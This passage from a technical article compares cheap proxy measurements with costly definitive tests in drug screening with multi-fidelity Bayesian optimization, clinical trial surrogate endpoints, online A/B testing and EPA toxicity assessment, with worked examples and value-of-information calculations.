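| Test | Chosen in round 1 | Results in round 1 | Chosen in round 2 | Results in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | 3,385 | 3,385 | 380 | 380 |
| Single dose | 261 | 40 | 336 | 70 |
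| Dose-response curve | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

At the stated prices, docking took 39 percent of the spending in round 1 and about 5 percent in round 2. As the model learned more, it moved from cheap tests towards expensive ones. (The paper puts the dose-response share in round 2 at 29 percent, but eight tests at a cost of 1 would be only about 10 percent.)

About half of the chosen molecules failed a computer check of whether the laboratory could make them, and others failed during synthesis. In round 1, the laboratory tried to make 79 molecules for the single-dose test and succeeded with 40, so each result took about two attempts and cost closer to 0.4 than the planned 0.2. Docking needs no synthesis, so these failures made it cheaper relative to the other tests than planned.

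The two rounds took a month and found several new inhibitors with an IC50 below one micromolar. None was as potent as trichostatin A, a natural product with an IC50 of 1.8 nanomolar. Docking was sometimes badly wrong. The molecule it ranked highest in round 1 blocked only 11 percent of the enzyme's activity in the single-dose test. McDonald and colleagues did not run a parallel search without docking, so nobody knows whether spending the docking money elsewhere would have led to better molecules.

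Using past data, they compared multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization (MFBO) with alternatives including single-fidelity Bayesian optimization and a fixed screening cascade. They measured how quickly each method rediscovered the best 2 percent of molecules in five sets with known IC50 values. The MFBO search started with results from all three tests for 5 percent of the molecules.

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization did best on two sets with diverse molecules and weak to moderate correlations between tests. On one of them, it found the best molecules about 30 percent faster than the next best method. On a set with strong correlations, the cascade did best, because the cheap tests already identified the best molecules and an adaptive search could add little. On a small set with little diversity and weak correlations, single-fidelity Bayesian optimization was the most efficient.

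These tests probably overstate how useful the single-dose proxy is. The team had no real single-dose results for the past molecules, so they calculated them from the IC50 values, which are what the proxy is meant to predict. A real single-dose test is noisy and barely distinguishes among the strongest inhibitors. At the dose used in the live search, the standard formula gives 99.5 percent inhibition for an IC50 of 100 nanomolar and 99.95 percent for 10 nanomolar, so a tenfold increase in potency would change the result by less than half a percentage point.

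McDonald and colleagues describe the correlation of 0.38 between tests in their live search as ideal for MFBO. Its square is about 0.14, far below the rule of thumb's limit of 0.8. Part of the explanation is that docking cost a hundredth as much as a dose-response curve. At that cost ratio, the one-step variance calculation requires a correlation of only 0.1. A single correlation also doesn't show differences between families of molecules. Docking may be useful for some families and useless for others, and the model can learn which from paired results.

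The two studies still disagree on one point. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues found that savings generally kept growing as the proxy improved. McDonald and colleagues selected subsets of nearly 10,000 molecules to have different correlations, and found that MFBO's advantage over SFBO was largest at an intermediate correlation. This is surprising because a more accurate proxy at the same price should be at least as useful to a model that uses it properly. One possible reason is that selecting molecules this way also changed how easily SFBO could find the best ones.

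They also checked whether inactive molecules with misleading docking scores would disrupt the search. MFBO found 37 percent of the best inhibitors when these decoys made up a quarter of the collection, and 38 percent when they made up half. So the search still worked when the proxy was wrong about many individual molecules, as long as the model had enough results from the other tests to learn when docking was reliable.

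### Checking a cheap test before paying for it

Mikkola and colleagues designed a method called *robust MFBO* (rMFBO) for cases where nobody knows in advance whether the proxy is any good. It runs two models side by side. The joint model learns from both sources, as in ordinary MFBO. The cautious model is an SFBO model that never sees proxy results directly. Each round goes as follows:

1. The cautious model picks the molecule it would measure next.
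2. The joint model picks the molecule and source it would use next.
3. The algorithm checks how well the joint model can already predict the measurement from step 1. The standard deviation of that prediction must be no more than a limit, *c*₁.
4. It also checks how much the test from step 2 would reveal about the highest value in the collection, per unit of cost. This must be at least *c*₂.
5. If both checks pass, the chemist runs the joint model's test. The cautious model receives the joint model's prediction for its own molecule, as if the chemist had measured it.
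6. If either check fails, the chemist measures the cautious model's molecule and gives the result to both models.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1, *c*₁ is 0.1, and the cautious model selects molecule C to measure. If the joint model predicts 0.62 for C with a standard deviation of 0.06, measuring C would add little information, so the algorithm moves on to the second check. If that passes too, the algorithm enters 0.62 for C and spends the money on the test the joint model selected. If the standard deviation is 0.25 instead, the chemist has to measure C.

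The cautious model therefore follows almost the same path as an ordinary SFBO search, but skips measurements whose results are already fairly predictable. The best molecule might be one for which the cautious model has only a predicted value, so at the end the chemist uses one reserved measurement on the most promising molecule that the joint model can predict accurately.

Both checks are necessary. In the experiments, setting *c*₁ to 0 turned the method into SFBO. With *c*₂ at 0, the method quickly became ordinary MFBO as *c*₁ increased, even when the proxy was irrelevant.

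### What the guarantee promises and what it costs

Mikkola and colleagues prove a "no harm" theorem. In simplified form, it guarantees with high probability that

shortfall of rMFBO ≤ shortfall of SFBO + ε × max(*TMd*^(*T*+1), 2)

Here *T* is the number of measurements the budget can buy and *d* is the number of inputs that describe a candidate. *M* measures how strongly small changes in the data affect the next choice, and its definition makes it at least 1. The user chooses a tolerance, ε, and a probability, *q*, and these determine the first limit:

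*c*₁ = ε / √(−2 ln(1 − *q*))

When ε is 0.1 and *q* is 0.9, *c*₁ is about 0.05. The full probability in the theorem is somewhat lower than *q*, and the difference depends on how smooth the target is.

The bound grows so quickly that it is almost useless for a real search. With two inputs and a budget of two measurements, *TMd*^(*T*+1) is at least 16, so an ε of 0.1 allows an extra shortfall of 1.6, which is more than any search can lose on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten measurements, the user would have to set *c*₁ to about 0.000002 to guarantee a loss below 0.1, and the search would then almost never use the proxy. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first rounds, and they expect the real loss to be much smaller because the second check rejects many proxy tests.

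The theorem also assumes that the joint model correctly describes how the two sources relate. If that model overestimates the proxy's reliability, the first check could pass when it should fail, and the cautious model would receive a false value.

The guarantee requires one extra definitive measurement, about 3 percent of a budget of 30, and the computing time to run two models. The method may also make less use of a good proxy than ordinary MFBO would.

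The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, the target was a standard test function with six inputs, and the proxy was an unrelated function that cost a fifth as much to evaluate. Ordinary MFBO with max-value entropy search never got as close to the best value as SFBO did, while rMFBO's results stayed close to SFBO's. rMFBO also remained steady when the researchers deliberately made the joint model overconfident in the proxy, so the weakness in the theorem's assumptions did not cause a failure in that test.

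With three proxies of different quality for the same target, ordinary MFBO used about 40 percent of its tests on proxies that were irrelevant or not worth their price. The robust version largely avoided those proxies and did better with all three acquisition functions. On a similar problem with two inputs, it did clearly better with only one of the three acquisition functions.

The caution built into rMFBO could make it slower than ordinary MFBO when the proxy was good. Mikkola and colleagues tuned a program that predicts the progression of diabetes, using a version with 10 decision trees as the proxy for one with 100. The proxy was very accurate and cost a tenth as much. With max-value entropy search, rMFBO was faster than SFBO and nearly as fast as ordinary MFBO. With another acquisition function, it led ordinary MFBO for the first half of the budget but then fell behind.

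A spending cap is a simpler protection. When Mikkola and colleagues raised the price of the irrelevant proxy to 0.8, ordinary MFBO still spent 82 percent of its budget on it with one acquisition function and 42 percent with another. A chemist with a budget of 30 measurements who limited proxies to 20 percent of spending would always have enough left for 24 measurements. But the cap would not keep misleading results out of the joint model, so the chemist would also need a model based only on measurements for comparison.

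## Proxy outcomes in clinical trials and online experiments

In medicine, a misleading proxy can lead doctors to prescribe a drug that kills patients, even if the proxy correlates well with survival. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s.

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats also prevent deaths. The proxy was the number of extra beats recorded by a portable heart monitor, and the target was survival.

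The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients with at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first tried to suppress the beats with one of three drugs and succeeded in 1,727 patients (75 percent). They randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Deaths from irregular heartbeats and nonfatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were expected to prevent, were 3.6 times as common with the drugs. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

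Every patient in the comparison had already done well on the proxy. Monitoring the hearts of ten thousand more people would only have confirmed that the drugs suppress extra beats.

### Correlation across patients and across treatments

Before the trial, doctors knew that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. This is an *individual-level* correlation. They needed an *intervention-level* correlation, which shows whether treatments that improve the proxy more also improve the target more. The items are patients in the first case and whole treatments in the second. (Predictive validity in drug screening is an intervention-level correlation, because each item is a candidate drug.)

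A proxy can predict patients' later outcomes well but be a poor predictor of a treatment's effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery. At any given time, patients with no cancer left by the time of surgery had less than half the others' risk of relapse, progression or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across trials, a treatment's effect on the share of such patients explained only 3 percent of the variation in its effect on later outcomes, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 25 percent.

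Someone who divides a budget between short and long trials is choosing among treatments, so ρ in the earlier formulas must be the intervention-level correlation. In the breast cancer example, ρ² is 0.03. Under the one-step variance calculation for choosing the next test, a short trial is therefore better value than a long one only if it costs less than 3 percent as much.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps. A treatment can affect survival in ways that bypass the proxy. Another factor, such as how advanced the cancer is, can affect both the proxy and survival, so the two correlate even if changing the proxy doesn't change survival. Finally, doctors may give stronger treatment to patients whose proxy results are poor. Those patients may then catch up, so the better initial treatment shows no survival advantage.

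### The surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a proxy outcome, or *surrogate*. Once we know a patient's proxy result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the final outcome. All of the treatment's benefits and harms must therefore act through the proxy.

When this fails, a treatment can improve a proxy associated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. In the following imaginary example, each group has 1,000 patients.

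| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with irregular heartbeats | 500 | 100 |
| Their risk of death | 10% | 15% |
| Patients with regular heartbeats | 500 | 900 |
| Their risk of death | 2% | 7% |
| Total deaths | 60 | 78 |

Irregular heartbeats are associated with a higher risk of death in both groups, and the drug reduces them by 80 percent. If the risk of death had stayed at 10 percent for patients with irregular heartbeats and 2 percent for those with regular ones, only 28 treated patients would have died. But the drug also adds 5 percentage points to every treated patient's risk, so 78 die. The example fails Prentice's criterion because patients with regular heartbeats have a 2 percent risk without the drug and a 7 percent risk with it.

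*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

1. Among treated patients, better proxy results go with better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of proxy results in the right direction, or at least does not worsen it.
3. Among patients with the same proxy result, the treatment does not worsen outcomes.

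The example meets the first two conditions but not the third. Researchers can check the third only by recording deaths among people who take the drug, which requires the expensive study that the proxy was supposed to replace.

Without that study, they have to rely on judgment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions from causal inference researcher Tyler VanderWeele. Might the treatment do harm that bypasses the proxy? Might something else explain the link between proxy and outcome? Might the treatment improve the proxy in some people, when the outcome depends on it in others? For example, a drug could suppress harmless extra beats in most patients while making dangerous ones more frequent in a few.

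### How much time a good proxy saves

Despite these failures, some trials can use a proxy instead of waiting for deaths. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that new blood pressure drugs need only be shown to lower blood pressure, because earlier trials had amply demonstrated that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes.

Buyse and colleagues report another example, an analysis of eight trials with 21,480 patients whose breast cancers had high levels of the protein HER2. The proxy was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The intervention-level R² was 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for 20 percent of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20 percent to die, so using the proxy could cut the time to a result roughly in half.

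According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a proxy highly reliable if the whole 95 percent interval for its intervention-level correlation is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. The HER2 proxy narrowly misses the threshold for high reliability, because its R² interval of 0.67 to 1.00 corresponds to correlations of 0.82 to 1.00. The proxy from the 12 breast cancer trials is clearly invalid, because its correlation is at most 0.50.

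A proxy can also lose its validity. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten early trials gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on the time until the cancer grows and effects on survival, but a later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to new treatments that patients could take once their cancer had grown. The early figure would have met the German standard for high reliability, but the later one is in the uncertain range.

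The time saved is often much less than seven years. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites a median saving of about 11 months for cancer trials that measure the time until the disease progresses instead of survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers 28 trials whose main outcome was a proxy. Survival was longer in 11 of them, but significantly longer in only 7. Some of the other drugs may also extend life, because a trial designed around a proxy can be too small or too short to show a survival benefit.

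*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes a safeguard for imperfect proxies called the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the proxy that makes harm to the target unlikely. Suppose that, based on earlier treatments, each point of improvement in the proxy predicts half a point in the target, with a standard deviation of 1 point around the prediction. A new treatment would then have to improve the proxy by about 3.9 points before the 95 percent interval for its effect on the target excluded harm. This threshold is reliable only if the new treatment resembles the earlier ones.

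### Learning from past online experiments

Medical researchers may have a dozen trials from which to estimate an intervention-level correlation, while online firms have hundreds or thousands of A/B tests, in which they randomly show users different versions of a product. The firms want to know how a change affects long-term use or revenue, but most tests are too short to measure this.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term data, at Netflix. Their index used 14 days of data to predict the average of the same outcome over 63 days. They compared this prediction with the measured 63-day average in 1,098 treatment groups from 200 tests.

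According to the paper, the short and long measurements led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. But its other figures imply at most 92.5 percent, since 21 percent of the long results were significant and only 13.5 percent of the short ones were. High agreement is easy to get when most changes have no detectable effect. Here, an index that never found an effect would still have agreed with the long measurements 79 percent of the time.

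Precision and recall are more informative. Of the changes that would have launched based on the index, 79 percent also had a significant benefit at 63 days (precision). Of all the changes with a significant benefit at 63 days, 65 percent would have launched (recall). None of the changes that would have launched was significantly harmful at 63 days.

Netflix would need about 1.5 (1/0.65) times as many short tests as long ones to find the same number of good changes. It could run up to four times as many, so the proxy looks worthwhile if the firm has enough equally good ideas to test and extra tests cost little. The comparison somewhat favours the index, because the 63-day average includes the index's 14 days and chance differences in those days affect both.

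Two months may also be too short for a definitive result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most thought effects rarely change sign over time, but they gave some important exceptions. In one, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

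A proxy can also fail once teams start optimizing for it. One participant gave the example of a firm that finds that effects on use at 7 days correlate with effects at 60 days. If a team then sends users a notification every seven days, use at 7 days will rise, but the team can no longer rely on the old correlation to predict the effect at 60 days.

### Noise that makes a proxy look better

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* why the correlation between measured effects can be misleading. If one group in a test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its short-term and long-term results will be higher, so the proxy and the target move together by chance.

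In their artificial example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise in the two measurements has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation between measured effects is therefore

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

More past tests of the same size would only make the estimate of this wrong figure more precise. Larger tests reduce the error because their results contain less noise. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), the slope between a short-term and a long-term measure at Netflix was about 50 percent steeper with one million users per test than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the shared noise reduced the bias by about 63 percent. Firms can also split each test's users at random and measure the proxy in one half and the target in the other,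 so that the two have separate noise.

Removing the shared noise gives a better estimate of the correlation but can make choosing among proxies harder. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 69 possible proxies in 262 tests at the fashion retailer Zalando. Proxies that tracked the target closely across customers also tended to track it across product changes, so the shared noise contained useful information about which proxies were best. In a simulation based on these tests, uncorrected estimates put 82 percent of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 73 and 64 percent for two methods that removed all the shared noise.

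This result depends on the individual-level and intervention-level correlations ranking the proxies similarly. Bibaut and colleagues describe a case where the two correlations have opposite signs, because people who click more also buy more, but clickbait can increase clicks and reduce purchases. A firm should therefore check uncorrected rankings with split samples before relying on them. It still needs the corrected correlation to decide how far to trust the proxy it chooses.

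### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the target:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Suppose one proxy is closely related to the target but noisy, and another is less closely related but less noisy. With one million users, the ratio of noise variance to the variance of true effects is 8 for the first proxy and 1 for the second. With ten million users, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.1.

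| Proxy | True correlation | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related, noisy | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Loosely related, precise | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Because the precise proxy is better in the small test and the closely related one is better in the large test, Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three proxies with weights that depended on the size of the test. On 307 real tests, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an older method. If effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the combination would get the direction of the true effect right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the older method. Many of the errors would involve effects close to zero, but the gain is still small.

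Sometimes a firm can measure the target in the same test as the proxy, but only very imprecisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives the best weights for combining the two measurements. In Chou's main simulated example, the true effects on the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.8. If we measure both effects in standard deviations, the target gets less than 1 percent of the weight with 1,000 users per group and about 44 percent with 20,000.

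A firm with a better proxy should also divide its users among more, smaller tests. Each user added to a test brings a smaller average return, so once tests are large enough to detect worthwhile effects, Chou finds it better to start a new test than to enlarge existing ones. This may not hold if the firm requires very strong evidence before launching a change. A better proxy lets a test detect worthwhile effects with fewer users, which leaves more users for other tests.

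### The winner is usually overrated

When a firm launches the version with the best proxy score, that version usually performs worse than its score suggests. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every score is unbiased, because the highest score probably reflects luck in the measurement as well as the version's quality.

With three equally good options, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the measurement error. With 30, it is too high by about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average of 0.54 when the three options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

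The remedy is to *shrink* each score towards the average:

best estimate = average + ρ² × (score − average)

This assumes normal distributions and a score equal to the true value plus independent error. Under these assumptions, ρ² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. An evaluator who has fitted the first section's straight line to paired measurements has already made this correction, because the slope *b* equals ρ² here.

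Suppose the true effects of product changes on long-term use average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The table shows the average result for the highest-scoring version.

| Versions tested | ρ | Winner's score | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Testing more versions still finds a better one, but the winner's score then overstates the improvement by more. With a ρ of 0.6, the firm should expect only 36 percent of the improvement that the score indicates.

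Shrinking the scores can change which version ranks first only if the versions differ in their average or their ρ, as when some have had better tests. For example, a version that scores 2.6 on a proxy with a ρ of 0.6 has an expected effect of 0.9, while one that scores 1.4 on a test with a ρ of 0.9 has an expected effect of 1.1 and is the better choice.

The firm needs to know the average and ρ for similar product changes, which it can estimate from past tests. The normal model may also be wrong, because Zhang and colleagues found more extreme measured effects than a normal distribution predicts. If those effects are real, the formula shrinks the best changes too much. If the firm wrongly assumes that the proxy and the target move in the same direction, shrinkage makes the predicted benefit smaller without showing that the change is harmful.

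The same problem affects the choice of a proxy as well as the choice of a screening cascade. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid it by using some of each test's users to decide which version to launch and the others to measure its benefit. Using this method on 123 past Netflix tests, they estimated that a new decision rule would increase the total benefit by 33 percent, and Netflix adopted the rule. At Zalando, Provenzano found that using the same customers for both steps made the uncorrected method for choosing proxies look more than twice as good as it did with separate customers.

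## Short toxicity tests compared with long animal studies

When regulators test a chemical that is already in use, people remain exposed to it until the results arrive. The harm from this delay can far outweigh the price of the test. Toxicity testing is unusual in that researchers have calculated the full value of a cheap test, including the effects of its errors and the harm done during the wait.

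The goal is to find the dose that people can take in without harm. The traditional definitive study is the two-year *rodent bioassay*, in which researchers usually give rats or mice at least three doses, with 100 or more animals per dose, and look for tumours and other damage. In *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the cost of the bioassay at $4 million. The bioassay takes about four years, and a full health assessment takes about four more. Only 15 percent of the chemicals in US commerce have data from traditional repeated-dose animal tests.

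### Is a rodent cancer test worth its price?

In 1988, Lave, Ennever, Rosenkranz and Omenn assessed whether using the rodent bioassay to detect human carcinogens was better than not testing. As Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) explain in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, the analysis used a table of four outcomes, based on whether a chemical causes cancer in people and whether the test is positive. A false negative leaves people exposed to a carcinogen, and a false positive leads to needless restrictions. The test is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected cost of these errors by more than the test costs. Lave and colleagues concluded that it is not worthwhile for most chemicals.

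Suppose a chemical has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it causes $1 million of health losses a year. Controls would prevent all the harm and cost $200,000 a year. Over 20 years, ignoring interest, leaving the chemical alone has an expected cost of $6 million and controlling it costs $4 million, so without a test the regulator should control it.

Now suppose a test classifies 95 percent of harmful chemicals and 95 percent of harmless ones correctly, and gives its result immediately.

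| Outcome | Chance | Cost over 20 years | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and controlled | 28.5% | $4 million | $1.14 million |
| Harmful but missed | 1.5% | $20 million | $0.30 million |
| Harmless but controlled | 3.5% | $4 million | $0.14 million |
| Harmless and cleared | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |

The total is $1.58 million, so the test saves $2.42 million and is not worth buying at $4 million. A test that is right only 85 percent of the time would save $1.66 million, so it would be well worth buying at $200,000.

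The real bioassay is probably less than 95 percent accurate. Gold, Manley and Ames found that chemicals that cause cancer in one rodent species also cause it in a second about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 between closely related animals, and rats resemble people much less than they resemble mice.

In *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws*, Manuppello and Willett (2008) argue that false positives are the main problem. They work for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes animal testing. In more than 500 bioassays by the US National Toxicology Program, 259 substances showed evidence of causing cancer, but the program later listed only 89 of them as known or probable human carcinogens. The other 170 may not all be false positives, because a substance may be missing from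 the list for lack of human evidence.

Defenders of long studies worry more about false negatives. Some want exposure to begin before birth and continue for 30 months or until the animals die naturally, so that fewer carcinogens are missed. Manuppello and Willett reply that older animals develop more tumours anyway. In drug testing, *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* reports that shorter tests on genetically engineered mice missed a considerable number of human carcinogens when researchers left out long-term rat studies. The shorter test saves about $750,000 per drug, but its speed can be worth far more to the manufacturer, because an extra year of patent protection could bring in a billion dollars. Patients are the ones harmed if the test misses a carcinogen, so the result of a cost-benefit calculation depends on whether it counts their losses as well as the manufacturer's.

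The cheapest proxies can also be weak predictors. One common test checks whether a chemical causes genetic mutations. According to Ames, Swirsky Gold and Shigenaga, 78 percent of chemicals that cause mutations also cause cancer in rodents, but so do 49 percent of chemicals that don't. With about 60 percent of all the chemicals causing cancer in rodents, the correlation between causing mutations and causing cancer is only about 0.3.

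### Adding the cost of delay

Hagiwara and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to include waiting time:

net benefit = value of an immediate result − cost of delay − price of the test

Multiplying the stakes for the imaginary chemical by 100 shows how much delay matters. The chemical now causes $100 million of losses a year if it is harmful, and controls cost $20 million a year. The short test is right 85 percent of the time, takes six months and costs $200,000. The long study is right 95 percent of the time, takes eight years and costs $4 million. There are no controls until the result arrives, so the expected loss from each year of waiting is $30 million.

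Waiting eight years for the long study costs $240 million. The regulator then follows the result for the remaining 12 years, which costs 12/20 of $158 million, or $95 million. Adding the price of the study brings the total to $339 million. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Expected cost with an immediate result | Cost of delay | Price | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
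| Control now, without a test | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Short test | 234 | 9 | 0.2 | 243 | 157 |
| Long study | 158 | 177 | 4 | 339 | 61 |

The short test is less accurate but more valuable, because waiting for the long study costs more than 40 times the study's price. If both results were immediate, the long study would be the better choice. Waiting costs so much because people are already exposed. For a product that is not yet in use, such as an unreleased AI model, waiting would instead postpone the benefits.

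The full framework replaces "harmful" and "harmless" with a range of possible toxicities. The share of people harmed is

*R* = Φ((μ_exp − μ_tox) / √(σ_exp² + σ_tox²))

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve, as before. On a scale of powers of ten, μ_exp is the average exposure and μ_tox the average dose that causes harm, while the two σ terms describe how much people vary in each. If the average exposure is a hundredth of the average harmful dose and both σ terms are 0.5, then *R* is Φ(−2.83), or 0.23 percent. In a population of 330 million, that is about 770,000 people. Toxicity tests reduce the uncertainty about μ_tox but not about exposure.

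Hagiwara and colleagues consider two types of regulator. A *benefit-risk* regulator chooses the reduction in exposure that minimises the combined cost of controls and ill health. A *target-risk* regulator ignores the cost of controls and acts only when there is at least a 95 percent chance that the risk exceeds a fixed limit.

They first compared two hypothetical tests, one that cost $5,000 and took a year and another that cost $5 million and took five years. For a benefit-risk regulator who knew little about a potentially fatal chemical, the quick test had a net benefit of $7.0 billion and the slow one a net loss of $2.3 billion. When the regulator knew more at the start, the slow test had a slightly higher net benefit, at $696 million compared with $646 million. But the quick test still returned far more per dollar, which matters when a fixed budget has to cover thousands of untested chemicals.

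### EPA's five-day test

The EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP) uses a short rat study to set a safe dose for chemicals with no suitable animal or human data. It has four main steps:

1. Researchers give male and female rats a range of doses for five days.
2. They measure gene activity in at least 12 tissues and group the genes by biological process.
3. They estimate the dose at which the most sensitive group starts to change, and take the lower end of the uncertainty range.
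4. They convert this to an equivalent human dose and divide it by a safety factor.

*The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, 2024) describes the use of ETAP on MOPA, one of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. The most sensitive response was in the uterus, at 0.121 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing the equivalent human dose of 0.0279 by 300 gave a safe dose of about 0.00009. EPA's limits for three related chemicals range from about 30 times lower than this to 5 times higher.

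EPA's 2023 draft compared ETAP with the two-year bioassay and traditional assessment.

| | ETAP | Traditional process |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the test | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Time to a finished assessment | 6 months | 8 years |
| Typical error in the harmful dose afterwards | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 2.1 |
| Share of the initial variance removed | 81% | 88% |

Before any test, the typical error is a factor of about 8. The shares of variance correspond to a ρ of 0.90 for ETAP and 0.94 for the traditional process. The two values are close because neither test removes the uncertainty about how rats differ from people, which accounts for about three quarters of the bioassay's error variance.

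The draft sorted 1,578 chemicals into nine groups by the level and variability of exposure. For its main scenarios, it assumed that all 330 million people in the United States are exposed, that each case of illness costs $10,000 a year, and that eliminating exposure would cost $23.1 billion a year. It counted costs over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent a year, and allowed two years to put controls in place after a decision. The table gives results, in billions of dollars, for a benefit-risk regulator and chemicals with medium variability of exposure.

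| Average exposure | Test | Value of an immediate result | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ETAP | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Low | Traditional | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Medium | ETAP | 133 | 12 | 121 |
| Medium | Traditional | 143 | 169 | −26 |
| High | ETAP | 88 | 70 | 17 |
| High | Traditional | 103 | 952 | −849 |

Test prices are too small to show up in these figures. A negative net benefit means the regulator would do better to act immediately on what is already known.

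EPA then varied the assumptions, for a total of 153 scenarios with each type of regulator. For the benefit-risk regulator, ETAP had the higher net benefit in 124 scenarios and neither test was worthwhile in the other 29. For the target-risk regulator, 140 scenarios required a test, and ETAP had the higher net benefit in 127 of them. ETAP is not necessarily best for the same share of real chemicals, since more than half of the scenarios only divide the exposure groups more finely.

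Outside experts reviewed the draft in the *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (2024). They found the general approach sound, but warned that the result depends on the assumptions and does not justify abandoning traditional assessments in other contexts. They also suggested trying time horizons other than 20 years. EPA expects a longer horizon to reduce ETAP's advantage, because the regulator would have more time to use the better information.

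### Acting while the test is under way

The benefit-risk results depend especially on the assumption that a regulator who orders a test cannot cut exposure until the result arrives. For medium exposure, the best decision without a test is to cut exposure by 78 percent immediately. Much of the loss from delay therefore comes from postponing controls that already look worthwhile.

In the imaginary example, controls each year cost $20 million and prevent an expected $30 million of harm. Keeping them in place during the long study raises the study's net benefit from $61 million to $141 million, close to the short test's $157 million.

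The regulator can also start both tests together, act on the short test after six months, and follow the long study once it is complete. The net benefit is then $198 million, about $42 million more than with the short test alone, after paying for the long study. So the long study can be worth funding even when there is a strong case for not waiting eight years for its result.

EPA says it may retire an ETAP assessment if traditional studies and a full assessment later become available. The best plan could depend on whether the law lets a regulator impose controls before it has any test results.

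### If the short test is biased

Harrill reports a correlation of 0.91 between the doses at which ETAP detects changes in gene activity and the doses at which long studies find damage. The two doses typically differed by a factor of 3.7. In the draft, EPA added all of this disagreement to ETAP's uncertainty, so ETAP removed 60 percent of the variance instead of 81 percent. Its net benefit for medium exposure fell only from $121 billion to $101 billion. For high exposure, its net benefit became negative, so immediate controls were better than either test. For the target-risk regulator, the traditional process became better than ETAP in all three low-exposure scenarios.

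This calculation treats the disagreement as random, but a consistent bias can do more damage. Suppose the imaginary short test makes every chemical look safer than it is, by one standard deviation of the test's own error, and the regulator doesn't know. The test detects only 51 percent of harmful chemicals instead of 85 percent, although it clears 98 percent of harmless ones. Its net benefit falls from $157 million to $33 million, below the long study's $61 million. If the test makes chemicals look more harmful by the same amount, its net benefit is still $125 million, because needless controls cost much less than missed harm.

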